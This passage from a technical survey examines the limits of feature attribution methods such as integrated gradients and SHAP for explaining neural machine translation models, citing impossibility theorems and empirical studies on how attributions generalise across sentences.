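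$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

They call an explanation informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})$ is strictly smaller than $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

Whether an explanation passes this test depends on the starting set. If we know that the model is linear, its output and gradient at a single point determine the whole function. If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, its gradient at $x_0$ tells us nothing about its behavior outside a tiny region around $x_0$, because we can bend any function in the set within that region to give it the required gradient and leave it unchanged everywhere else.

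Gradients become informative again if both the function's steepness and how quickly its slope changes are limited. A limit on steepness alone is enough only if the explanation comes with a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of $x_0$.

The result also applies to some methods that look beyond the immediate neighbourhood. SHAP, a widely used method, averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features, replacing the features left out with values from other data. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points. They leave open whether integrated gradients is informative, since its path crosses a larger part of the input space.

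An explanation counts as informative as long as it rules out some possible behaviour of the network, so even an informative gradient may not be very useful for translation. If the network's output can change steeply, the gradient may constrain its behaviour only for input changes much smaller than the distance between the embeddings of *account* and *river*.

### One score, opposite slopes

Integrated gradients can also mislead about inputs close to the one it explains. Take a model with a single input feature *t*, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, and compare two possible output functions:

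$$f(t) = t \qquad\qquad g(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & \text{if } t \le 0.5 \\ 2 - t & \text{if } t > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The function *f* rises steadily from 0 to 1. The function *g* rises with slope 3 to a peak of 1.5, then falls with slope −1 until it also reaches 1. The distance from the baseline is 1, so integrated gradients equals the average slope:

$$\mathrm{IG}(f) = 1 \times 1 = 1 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IG}(g) = 3 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times 0.5 = 1$$

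*f* and *g* both get a score of 1, but raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises *f* to 1.1 and lowers *g* to 0.9. A reader therefore can't infer from the score alone that more of the feature means more output.

The cause is completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the change in the function's output from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends, whatever happens in between. With one feature, every complete method must give that feature a score of 1 for both *f* and *g*.

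Two functions can also match around an input and still get different scores. The function $u(t) = \max(t, 0.8)$ is identical to *f* for every input above 0.8, but its score is only $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ because it has a different value at the baseline.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that an attribution method cannot drop the baseline and make its scores add up to the output itself if it must also give zero to features that the model ignores. For example, a model that outputs 5 for every input ignores all its features, so their scores would all have to be zero and also add up to 5.

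### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise the one-feature case. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. If $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature *j* and $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be one input or a distribution over many, the two properties are:

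$$\text{Complete:}\quad \sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

$$\text{Linear:}\quad f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j)$$

Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to feature *j* near the input, for example "it rises" (the null hypothesis) and "it falls" (the alternative). The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule *h*, which gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure the quality of the rule:

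$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f, \mu, x))\big] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f, \mu, x))$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ contain the models that fit each description. Taking the infimum (inf) scores the rule on the least favourable model in the set.

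The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks built from ReLU units meet this condition at moderate size. The result is then

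$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with a fixed probability gets $\mathrm{Spec} = 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$. No rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than this random guessing.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues construct models like *f* and *g* that combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution score. They fix the curve near the input, then adjust its slope further away until the average output over the baseline produces the required score. This gives them one rising and one falling model with the same score $\varphi$. The rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h(\varphi)$ for both, so specificity is at most $1 - h(\varphi)$, sensitivity is at most $h(\varphi)$, and their sum is at most 1.

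Word embeddings are made of continuous numbers, so the assumption about inputs can hold for a translation model, although actual words occupy only isolated points in the embedding space. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values, but they do not write it out.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

The theorem doesn't cover prediction difference, attention weights or plain gradients, because they are not complete. The *bank* example still applies to them, because it requires only that a method examine a limited set of inputs.

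A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule could fail on a few contrived models and still work for almost every model that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result for the functions $ax^n - x$, where *n* is fixed at 2 or more and *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the input *x* = 1, for a certain range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

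They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

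These experiments are good evidence that the problem the theorem describes isn't limited to contrived functions. But they didn't include text, and a pixel is a much smaller part of an image than a word is of a sentence, so they don't show how often integrated gradients would be misleading about a translation model.

Plain gradients do work for testing whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can reach perfect specificity and sensitivity on this task, and that complete and linear methods can fail at it. In the case of *f* and *g*, the gradient at *t* = 1 is +1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, which separates them.

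How small the change has to be depends on the model, so the smoothness conditions of Günther and colleagues matter here. Replacing *account* with *river* jumps from one embedding to another, so a correct gradient at *account* may not predict the model's output for *river*.

### Correlated words and retrained models

So far the model has been fixed. A different problem arises if we want the ranking of words to describe what training on this data generally produces, rather than what one trained network happens to do. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can have all three of these properties:

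- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on feature *j* than on feature *k*, the ranking puts *j* above *k*.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" has nothing to do with scores adding up here. The theorem also concerns global importance, meaning a feature's average importance over a dataset.

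The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features *j* and *k* in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on *j* and another that relies more on *k*. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features higher, say *j*. Because it is stable, it ranks *j* higher for both models. But to be faithful to the model that relies more on *k*, it must rank *k* higher, which is a contradiction.

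Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property. Their full Lean development contains 305 theorems and lemmas, and while writing it they found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions for other results.

In practice, whether the Rashomon property holds depends on how correlated two features are and how similar they are in importance. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, the importance order of at least one correlated pair was unstable, with more than 10% of the models disagreeing with the majority. Correlation is not enough to make the order unstable if one feature is much more important than the other. In data from the loan company Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but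 age mattered about three times as much and the order never changed.

Many words in a sentence could meet both conditions. In the running example, the source word *angenommen* and the prefix word *adopted* carry much of the same information. One training run might produce a model that relies more on *angenommen* to predict *proposal*, and another might produce an equally good model that relies more on *adopted*. A ranking from either model would be faithful to that model but might change if the model were retrained. This is an inference from the theorem; Caraker and colleagues have not extended it to words in a sentence.

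They report some suggestive evidence from DistilBERT, a small language model. They trained it five times to classify the sentiment of sentences and ranked tokens by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs, and the pair *not* and *bad* had a flip rate of 40%. Five models give only a coarse estimate, and attention is a doubtful measure of importance.

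The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many trained models, 25 in most of the examples, and report a tie where the order isn't reliable. The averaged scores describe the training procedure. Someone investigating a single deployed translation model can keep that model's own ranking, since the instability appears only when the model changes.

### Wrong about one sentence, or uninformative about others

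An unfaithful attribution misdescribes how the model translated a particular sentence, and a better method can correct it. But even a faithful attribution can carry no information about other sentences. For example, no method that examines only the sentence about a bank account can show whether the model has learned to translate *bank* as *Ufer* when it means a riverbank.

The score of 1 for the function *g* correctly measures the change from the baseline and is wrong only if someone reads it as the slope at the input.

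Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give a clear example of an attribution that is wrong about its own input. Their model has six independent features and uses the last one as a switch:

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0 \\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

For an input with a negative $X_6$, the output is $X_1 + X_2$. SHAP still gives credit to $X_3$ and $X_4$ unless they equal their averages. This happens because SHAP also averages over other values of $X_6$, some of which make the output depend on $X_3$ and $X_4$. The error remains even when the SHAP values are calculated exactly.

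Their alternative, R-LOCO, explains groups of inputs that behave alike. It trains one predictor on all the features and others that each leave one feature out. For every input, it records how much each omission worsens the prediction. It then clusters inputs with similar records and gives each input its cluster's average importance scores. If a cluster lies entirely on one side of the switch, the scores depend only on the formula that applies there. If the cluster includes inputs from the other side, the error grows with their share.

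Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial functions with known answers. The table shows the share of the truly important features that each method ranked at the top.

| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO, given the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| One global ranking for all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
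| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

On these functions, SHAP did worse than a single global ranking that ignores the individual input. The gap between the first two rows shows how much the results depend on finding the right groups. The functions switch abruptly between a few formulas, which suits a method based on groups. In tests on two real tabular datasets, R-LOCO did best on one and had mixed results on the other. Amoukou and Brunel did not test R-LOCO on text.

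They also describe a function on which the grouping fails. It equals $X_2$ when $X_1$ is positive or zero, and $-X_2$ when $X_1$ is negative. Each feature's recorded importance is the same on both sides, so the method merges two opposite behaviours. Adding the direction of each effect to the record solves the problem in this case.

A similar problem could arise with the *bank* example. Model A relies on *bank* and *account* to produce *Bank*, and on *bank* and *river* to produce *Ufer*. If the records show only that the noun and one context word mattered, the two uses will look alike, so a regional method for translation would probably have to record the output word as well.

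### Asking the model directly

Once the question is precise, running the model many times can settle it without any attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues work this out for the question of whether a feature affects the output within a distance $\delta$ of the input. The user tries *n* random values of the feature and concludes that it matters if any of them moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$. If the slope of the model never exceeds *L*, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

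$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For *L* = 1, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

To find out whether a translation model has learned *Ufer*, a researcher can have it translate sentences about river banks. One correct use of the word shows that it has. If the word never appears in 300 randomly chosen sentences of this kind, the model might still use it in 1% of such cases, but the chance of that result would then be only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The researcher must first think of testing sentences about rivers, though, and nothing in the account sentence suggests doing so.

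Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, use repeated queries to turn an explanation of one input into a claim about many. They look for a certificate, a small set *C* of features that nearly fixes the output by itself:

$$\Pr_{y}\big[f(y) \ne f(x) \mid y_C = x_C\big] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, among random inputs *y* that share the features in *C* with the original input *x*, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ get a different output. For the account sentence, a certificate might consist of *bank* and *account*, meaning that the model produces *Bank* in at least 95% of sentences that contain both.

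The algorithm finds certificates by following one branch of a decision tree that approximates the whole model. It never builds the full tree, which could be enormous, but its explanations are consistent with one another because they all come from the same tree. For most inputs, it guarantees a certificate whose size depends on how complex the model's certificates are on average, not on the total number of features.

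The guarantee applies to yes-or-no features and inputs drawn uniformly at random. Random combinations of words are rarely sentences, so a certificate for a translation model would have to come from tests on real text. The 95% would then hold only for similar text.

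## Drawing general rules from many attributions

Researchers can try to overcome these limits by collecting attributions from many sentences and looking for patterns. In the *bank* example, a corpus that includes sentences about rivers would reveal the difference between the two models, because Model A would translate *bank* as *Ufer* in those sentences and give high scores to *bank* and *river*. The theory about single explanations does not rule out this approach. Whether it works depends on how many sentences researchers examine and what information they keep from each one.

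### Testing a rule suggested by one example

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) presents a way to test such generalisations, using sentiment classification rather than translation. The model it examines, a version of the language model RoBERTa, labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and is right 95.6% of the time. In one positive sentence, SHAP gave the word *memorable* a score of 0.479 on a scale from −1 to 1, and *for* a score of −0.02. These two scores are not enough to show that the model generally relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like *for*.

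To check a conclusion of this kind, Zhou and colleagues write it as a rule with two parts. An applicability function *a(u)* equals 1 for the words the rule is about and 0 for all others, and a behaviour function *b(u)* gives the range in which their scores should fall. The *memorable* rule applies to every word that human raters judged more positive than *memorable*, and its range is 0.479 to 1. Three numbers then describe the quality of a rule:

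$$\text{Coverage} = \Pr[a(u) = 1] \qquad\qquad \text{Validity} = \Pr[e(u) \in b(u) \mid a(u) = 1]$$

$$\text{Sharpness} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \mathbb{P}_E\big(b(u) \setminus \{e(u)\}\big) \mid a(u) = 1\big]$$

Here *u* is one occurrence of a word in a sentence, *e(u)* is its attribution score, and $\mathbb{P}_E$ is the distribution of scores over all words. Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to, and validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range. Sharpness is low when the range is wide enough to fit almost any word's score.

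The *memorable* rule covered 1.6% of the words in the corpus and held for only 3.1% of them. To raise its validity to 90.4%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which lowered its sharpness from 99.8% to 28.6%. About 71% of all word scores fall in the wider range, so the new rule shows little more than that positive words rarely have clearly negative scores. The expectation about words like *for* did somewhat better, as a range of −0.05 to 0.05 was right for 64% of them.

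Most people would look at more than one sentence before generalising if they easily could, so Zhou and colleagues also simulated users who inspect 1, 10 or 30 sentences. Some users start with a belief, such as that more positive words get higher scores, and adjust it to fit the examples. Others use the range that contains the middle 90% of the scores they observed, and a third group makes a separate rule for every word they have seen. The table shows how valid the resulting rules are on new sentences, averaged over five random selections.

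| Rule | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences | Sharpness at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, adjusted belief | 63% | 71% | 66% | 56% |
| Function words, adjusted belief | 58% | 56% | 57% | 55% |
| Positive words, observed range | 45% | 75% | 82% | 26% |
| Function words, observed range | 73% | 84% | 86% | 24% |
| One rule per word | 41% | 68% | 78% | 39% |

Inspecting more sentences does not help much when the starting belief is wrong. The observed ranges become more reliable, but largely because they become wider. The word-by-word rules are built to fit the inspected sentences perfectly, but they fail on 22% of the words they cover in new sentences. Thirty sentences already produce more than 500 rules, and similar words have very different ranges.

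With more data and automatic tuning, Zhou and colleagues could do better. They spent about three hours writing nine rules on 300 sentences, covering every word. On 1,910 new sentences the rules were valid 89.4% of the time, but a random score would have fallen within the predicted range about 74% of the time. But they also found that function words can affect the prediction more than strongly emotional ones and tend to have positive scores, which casual inspection could miss. They attribute this to the way SHAP hides words. Hiding function words makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the model rates ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

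The study's second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, is closer to translation because a word's importance depends on its counterpart in another sentence. Using a separate rule for each word produced over 2,000 rules, which covered 82.3% of the words in new questions and were valid for 84.4% of those. Eleven handwritten rules covered all the words, with 90.0% validity and almost the same sharpness. Some of the handwritten rules use context, for example by requiring that a word and its match in the other question have similar scores. Such rules would probably be even more necessary for a translation model, since the score of *Vorschlag* depends on whether the model is about to produce *proposal* or *the*.

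*EMMM, Explain Me My Model!* (2025) provides more recent evidence that context matters, from a system that detects machine-written dialogue. The researchers collected the words with high attributions over the whole dataset and, separately, for each dialogue act (what an utterance does in the conversation). They then tested how well each collection identified the words that drive a single prediction. The collections for separate dialogue acts did significantly better in every setting. The words that mattered most across the whole dataset were too general to describe a particular utterance.

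All these rules describe attribution scores rather than the model itself, so even a perfectly valid rule about SHAP scores inherits any error in SHAP. Sentiment classification has only two possible outputs, whereas a translation model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step. A rule about a translation model's behaviour therefore has to specify which output the words lead to.

### Averages over word classes

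For translation, He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, generalised by averaging. They computed integrated gradients with 300 steps for every pair of a source word and an output word. For each source word *m*, they added up the scores for all output words *n*, then applied a softmax so that the importance values in a sentence sum to one:

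$$w_m = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_n \mathrm{IG}_m^n\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\sum_n \mathrm{IG}_j^n\big)}$$

They first tested whether these values reflected importance by damaging the words rated most important and measuring how far the BLEU score fell. They deleted words, set their embeddings to zero, or replaced them with other words of the same part of speech. With five damaged words per sentence, Chinese–English scores fell more than 4 BLEU points further when integrated gradients chose the words than when they were chosen at random. Choosing words by attention lowered scores more than random choice did, but about 1 point less than integrated gradients. The ranking was the same for all three kinds of damage, so it does not depend on setting embeddings to zero, which could favour integrated gradients because they use all-zero embeddings as their baseline.

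Another comparison shows the limits of scoring words separately. An erasure method set one word at a time to zero and used the resulting drop in BLEU as the word's importance. When the researchers removed a single word, the words chosen by erasure were more damaging to lose than those chosen by integrated gradients. Integrated gradients were more effective once two or more words were removed, even though erasure had the advantage of using the reference translations.

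The values can also help find source words that a model leaves untranslated, because those words should contribute little to the output. Annotators marked 553 untranslated words in 500 Chinese–English translations, and He and colleagues tried to find them by flagging the least important words in each sentence. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged words that are untranslated with the share of untranslated words that the method finds. A perfect score is 1.

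| Method | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% flagged | Lowest 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |
| Erasure | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |

Even with the best of these scores, a human checker would still have to do much of the work. That score is still evidence that the attributions reflect something real about the translation, since the annotators worked independently of them.

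To generalise across sentences, He and colleagues compared each word class's share of the total importance with its share of the words. Nouns make up 38.3% of the Chinese source words and receive 40.7% of the importance, a relative increase of 6.27%. They did the same for fertility, the number of target words a source word yields.

| Source words | Chinese–English | English–French | English–Japanese |
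|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | +6.27% | +4.11% | −7.95% |
| Verbs | −3.03% | −10.27% | −3.15% |
| Prepositions | −8.93% | +10.00% | +17.05% |
| Punctuation | −4.38% | −9.00% | +25.47% |
| Fertility of two or more | +67.82% | +9.52% | +22.22% |
| Fertility of zero | −14.77% | −8.14% | −6.69% |

The most surprising figure is for punctuation in English–Japanese. He and colleagues conjecture that punctuation marks off groups of words and so helps the model reorder them for Japanese. They found a similar increase of 34.07% from Japanese to English, and nouns also gained importance when translating from English to Chinese (7.99%). They therefore suggest that the pattern depends more on the language pair than on the direction of translation.

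A simpler explanation accounts for at least part of the fertility figures. The method sums scores over all output words, so when a source word yields two target words, both can add to its score. Any competent model would probably show a large increase for such words, whatever else it had learned.

*Which Tokens Need Context?* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of such a pattern can come from the languages themselves. The researchers measured fertility by part of speech in human translations. English determiners such as *the* yielded an average of 0.74 words in German but only 0.57 in Hindi, while English auxiliary verbs yielded 0.67 in German and 0.90 in Hindi. Two models could therefore show different class averages because they translate into different languages. Learning about a particular model would require comparing it with another model, or with human translators,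 on the same sentences.

The measuring tool can also affect such averages. When Appicharla and colleagues added the preceding sentence to the source, the fertility of pronouns fell by 11.5% to 13.4%, because the alignment tool linked some target words to the added sentence. They interpret this as the context taking over part of the pronouns' role in the translation. But adding a randomly chosen sentence also lowered pronoun fertility, by 7.4% to 11.5%, so some of the drop probably comes from the tool linking similar words wherever they appear.

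Even if a class average reflects only the model, it doesn't show how the model translates any particular word. The procedure used by He and colleagues loses this information in stages. Adding up the scores over the output removes the link between *Vorschlag* and *proposal*. The softmax then turns the sums into shares, so a word's importance can rise just because the sums for other words in its sentence fell. Averaging over nouns then removes *Vorschlag*. A model that translates *bank* only as *Bank* and a model that can also translate it as *Ufer* could both give nouns 41% of the importance.

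Work on language models that translate has mostly grouped the input differently, by parts of the prompt. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) gives a model five example translations before the sentence to translate. It adds up the token scores within each part of the prompt and averages the totals over the tokens the model generates. The attribution method needs so much memory that the researchers had to leave out samples with long prompts, and the averages describe only the shorter ones. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) examines ambiguous pronouns and calculates how much of the total attribution goes to a chosen set of tokens *S*, such as the noun to which the pronoun refers:

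$$\mathrm{AP}(S) = 100\% \times \frac{\sum_{t \in S} a_t}{\sum_{t \in X} a_t}$$

Here $a_t$ is the score of token *t* and *X* is the whole input. The researchers used two attribution methods because different methods often disagree. Such percentages can indicate whether a model uses the right part of a document, but like the averages over word classes, they contain no list of translations.

### Where averaging helps

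Averaging can also reveal a pattern that no single attribution shows. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose between words when the correct choice depends on context, such as *er*, *sie* and *es* as the German for *it*. They wanted to find the attention heads that would improve this choice if they attended more strongly to a relevant word. Testing every head directly would have taken thousands of runs per model, so they used gradients to select candidates.

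Their gradients concern the attention weights rather than the input words. For each example *d*, they define a loss $\mathcal{L}^d$ that is positive when the model gives a wrong pronoun a higher probability than the right one, and zero otherwise. They then average over the dataset *D*:

$$G = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \max_{i,j}\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}^d}{\partial S_{ij}}\right)$$

$S_{ij}$ is a head's attention weight from token *i* of the ambiguous word to token *j* of the clue. A large *G* suggests that more attention to the clue would help.

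Maka and colleagues forced three heads to attend to the clue at levels between 0.01 and 0.99 and recalculated the gradients at each level. For individual examples, the gradients rose and fell and sometimes changed sign, so the same head could look helpful at one level and harmful at another. The averages over the dataset changed steadily in one direction.

They checked the averages by comparing them with the effect of setting the attention to 0.99. For EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual model, the ranking by *G* had an average precision of 0.54 at identifying the heads that improved accuracy, where 1 would mean that all of these heads ranked above all the others. When the researchers instead used the gradient of the right pronoun's log-probability, without comparing it with the wrong pronouns, the average precision was only 0.005, even though they averaged this score over many examples too.

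Average attention was not a reliable guide either. One head attended strongly from the German pronoun to the English one, but setting that attention anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99 made no significant difference to accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads can do the same job.

Generalising about attention heads has an advantage over generalising about words because the model uses the same heads in every sentence. Each example therefore adds evidence about those heads, whereas evidence about a word such as *Vorschlag* comes only from sentences that contain it.

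### Attributions as translation rules

Li and colleagues kept the individual words. They ran a German–English model over a corpus with forced decoding and recorded its most probable next token at each step, $f(c_t)$. They then used an attribution method $\phi$ to select the *k* highest-scoring source words and the *k* highest-scoring prefix words, and treated the result as a translation rule:

$$\mathcal{W}_{\phi}^{k}(c_t) \rightarrow f(c_t)$$

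With *k* = 1, the running example might produce the rule "*Vorschlag* in the source and *adopted* in the prefix lead to *proposal*". Li and colleagues compare this to a word-level rule in SMT, with the prefix word partly filling the language model's role.

They use the rules to measure how faithful the attribution method is. If the selected words are the ones that mattered, it should be possible to predict the model's output from them alone. The ideal measure is the lowest prediction error that any proxy model *Q*, with parameters $\theta$, could achieve:

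$$\min_{Q}\,\min_{\theta}\; -\mathbb{E}_{c_t}\Big[\log Q\big(f(c_t) \mid \mathcal{W}_{\phi}^{k}(c_t); \theta\big)\Big]$$

Nobody can search through every possible proxy, so Li and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the rules from the training corpus and measured their perplexity on test data, with similar results for all three. For each attribution method, the table shows the number of rules and the perplexity of the proxy based on self-attention, the mechanism that Transformers use. The original model is a small Transformer trained on IWSLT German–English, a corpus of 167,000 sentence pairs, and *k* is 1.

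| Attribution method | Proxy perplexity | Distinct rules | Rules that occur once | Share that occur once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.5 | 1.62 million | 1.25 million | 77% |
| Gradient norm | 10.8 | 1.89 million | 1.54 million | 81% |
| Attention | 13.9 | 1.97 million | 1.65 million | 84% |
| Gradient times embedding | 119.5 | 2.62 million | 2.37 million | 90% |

A perplexity of 5.5 is low for a vocabulary of 8,876 tokens when the prediction uses only one source word and one prefix word. The methods ranked the same on French–English and Chinese–English and on three much larger corpora, from which Li and colleagues sampled a million sentence pairs each. Increasing *k* improved all the methods, but the best three gained little beyond *k* = 2.

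Li and colleagues needed to train a proxy. When they instead gave the original model the selected words and masked the rest, its perplexity was 54.3 with words selected by prediction difference and 13,400 with words selected by gradient times embedding. Part of this perplexity comes from the unfamiliar input, as with the zeroed words in prediction difference.

The proxy solves that problem but shares a weakness with the student model of Nourbakhsh and colleagues, because its hints depend on the output it has to predict. Selecting *Vorschlag* from six German words shows the proxy which word the model is translating at this step, and a proxy that has learned word translations well can predict the output from that. Low perplexity therefore shows that the selected words identify the output, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

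The comparison with word alignment fits this reading. Li and colleagues also calculated each method's alignment error rate, which ranked the methods in the same order as perplexity on two of three test sets. On the third, from the larger Chinese–English corpus, attention had a lower alignment error rate than gradient norm (42.1% against 49.3%) but a higher perplexity (27.3 against 16.5). Prediction difference was best on both measures on all three test sets. Perplexity also covers the 4.7% to 9.2% of target words that annotators had linked to nothing in the source, such as *as a result of* in one sentence.

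Nourbakhsh and colleagues ranked attention above the gradient methods, but they did not test prediction difference. Their student also received the whole source sentence and a complete map, whereas the proxies receive only a few words. The two studies agree that most of the useful information lies in the highest-scoring words. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate network to reproduce the maps, how well it matched the full distribution of scores correlated only weakly with the benefit to the student (0.27 to 0.56). Its success on the top three words correlated far more strongly, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to discard the lower-scoring words.

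### What a rule seen once is worth

These rules come closer to a lexicon than the output of any other method reported here, because they include both the source word and its translation. The problem is that they rarely repeat. Even for prediction difference, 1.25 million of the 1.62 million distinct rules occurred only once. Another 328,000 occurred 2 to 10 times, 31,200 occurred 11 to 100 times, and about 2,200 occurred more than 100 times.

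The rules are less sparse in use than they look from these figures, because at least half of the model's predictions follow a rule that recurs in the corpus. Even if every repeated rule occurred only as often as the lower end of its range, repeated rules would account for about 1.32 million predictions, compared with 1.25 million for rules seen once. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of concentration may explain why prediction difference performs best, since a proxy can learn more from patterns that repeat.

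A single occurrence is weak evidence that the model has learned a general rule. Suppose the words in a rule lead to its output with probability *p* in new sentences. At the usual 5% level, one occurrence excludes only values of *p* below 0.05. Ten independent occurrences without an exception would exclude values below 0.74, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. Relative frequency, which SMT uses to score phrase pairs, would give a probability of 1 in both cases.

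The rule may also omit the source word that determined the translation. In the account sentence, *bank* could be the top source word for *Bank* even though *account* ruled out *Ufer*. With *k* = 1, the rule would contain *bank* but not *account*, and would wrongly seem to apply to sentences about rivers. A competing rule will expose the mistake if the corpus has such sentences, but the mistake will stay hidden if the rule occurs only once and has no competitors.

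Some of the sparseness comes from including a prefix word. The following invented rules each occur once:

| Source word | Prefix word | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Vorschlag | adopted | proposal |
| Vorschlag | rejected | proposal |
| Vorschlag | new | proposal |
| Vorschlag | helpful | suggestion |

Without the prefix word, the rules become two dictionary entries for *Vorschlag*, with *proposal* at 75% and *suggestion* at 25%. This is much closer to a phrase table, but it no longer records that *helpful* favours *suggestion*. Li and colleagues count only the full combinations, so their figures do not measure how many one-off rules would merge this way.

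Merging would also add false entries, because every attribution method returns a highest-scoring source word, even when the source hardly mattered. In the *ladies and gentlemen* sentence that Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied, most of the attention went to the closing tokens. A rule based on attention could therefore pair a German full stop with *gentlemen*, and the entry would look sensible only while *ladies* remained in it. Unlike a word alignment, a list of top-scoring words cannot leave *gentlemen* or the full stop without a link. The phrase table that He, Wang and colleagues built in 2020 avoids this problem by starting from the model's correct predictions instead of its attribution scores.

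## Extracting a phrase table from what a model predicts correctly

An SMT system could build a phrase table from the same sentence pairs that an NMT model trains on. He et al. use the NMT model's predictions to decide which phrase pairs stay in such a table. If the model correctly predicts a stretch of the reference translation, they treat the phrase pairs inside that stretch as learned. If it gets a word wrong, they discard every phrase pair from that sentence that contains the word.

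### The mask

The procedure begins with word alignment. He and colleagues used fast_align, a tool that works from the sentence pairs alone and has no access to the NMT model. Next they run forced decoding on the training corpus. At each position *j* of the reference translation, they record whether the reference token was the model's top prediction:

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_j = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid y_{<j}, x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

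Whether a reference token gets a 1 or a 0 depends only on its probability rank. A token with a probability of 0.30 gets a 1 if every other token has a lower probability, but one with 0.45 gets a 0 if another token has 0.46.

Phrase extraction then follows the usual SMT rule that no word inside a phrase pair may link to a word outside it. In symbols, let *A* be the set of links between source positions *i* and target positions *j*. A phrase pair made of source words *a* to *b* and target words *c* to *d* is consistent with the alignment if

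$$\forall (i,j) \in A:\quad a \le i \le b \;\Leftrightarrow\; c \le j \le d$$

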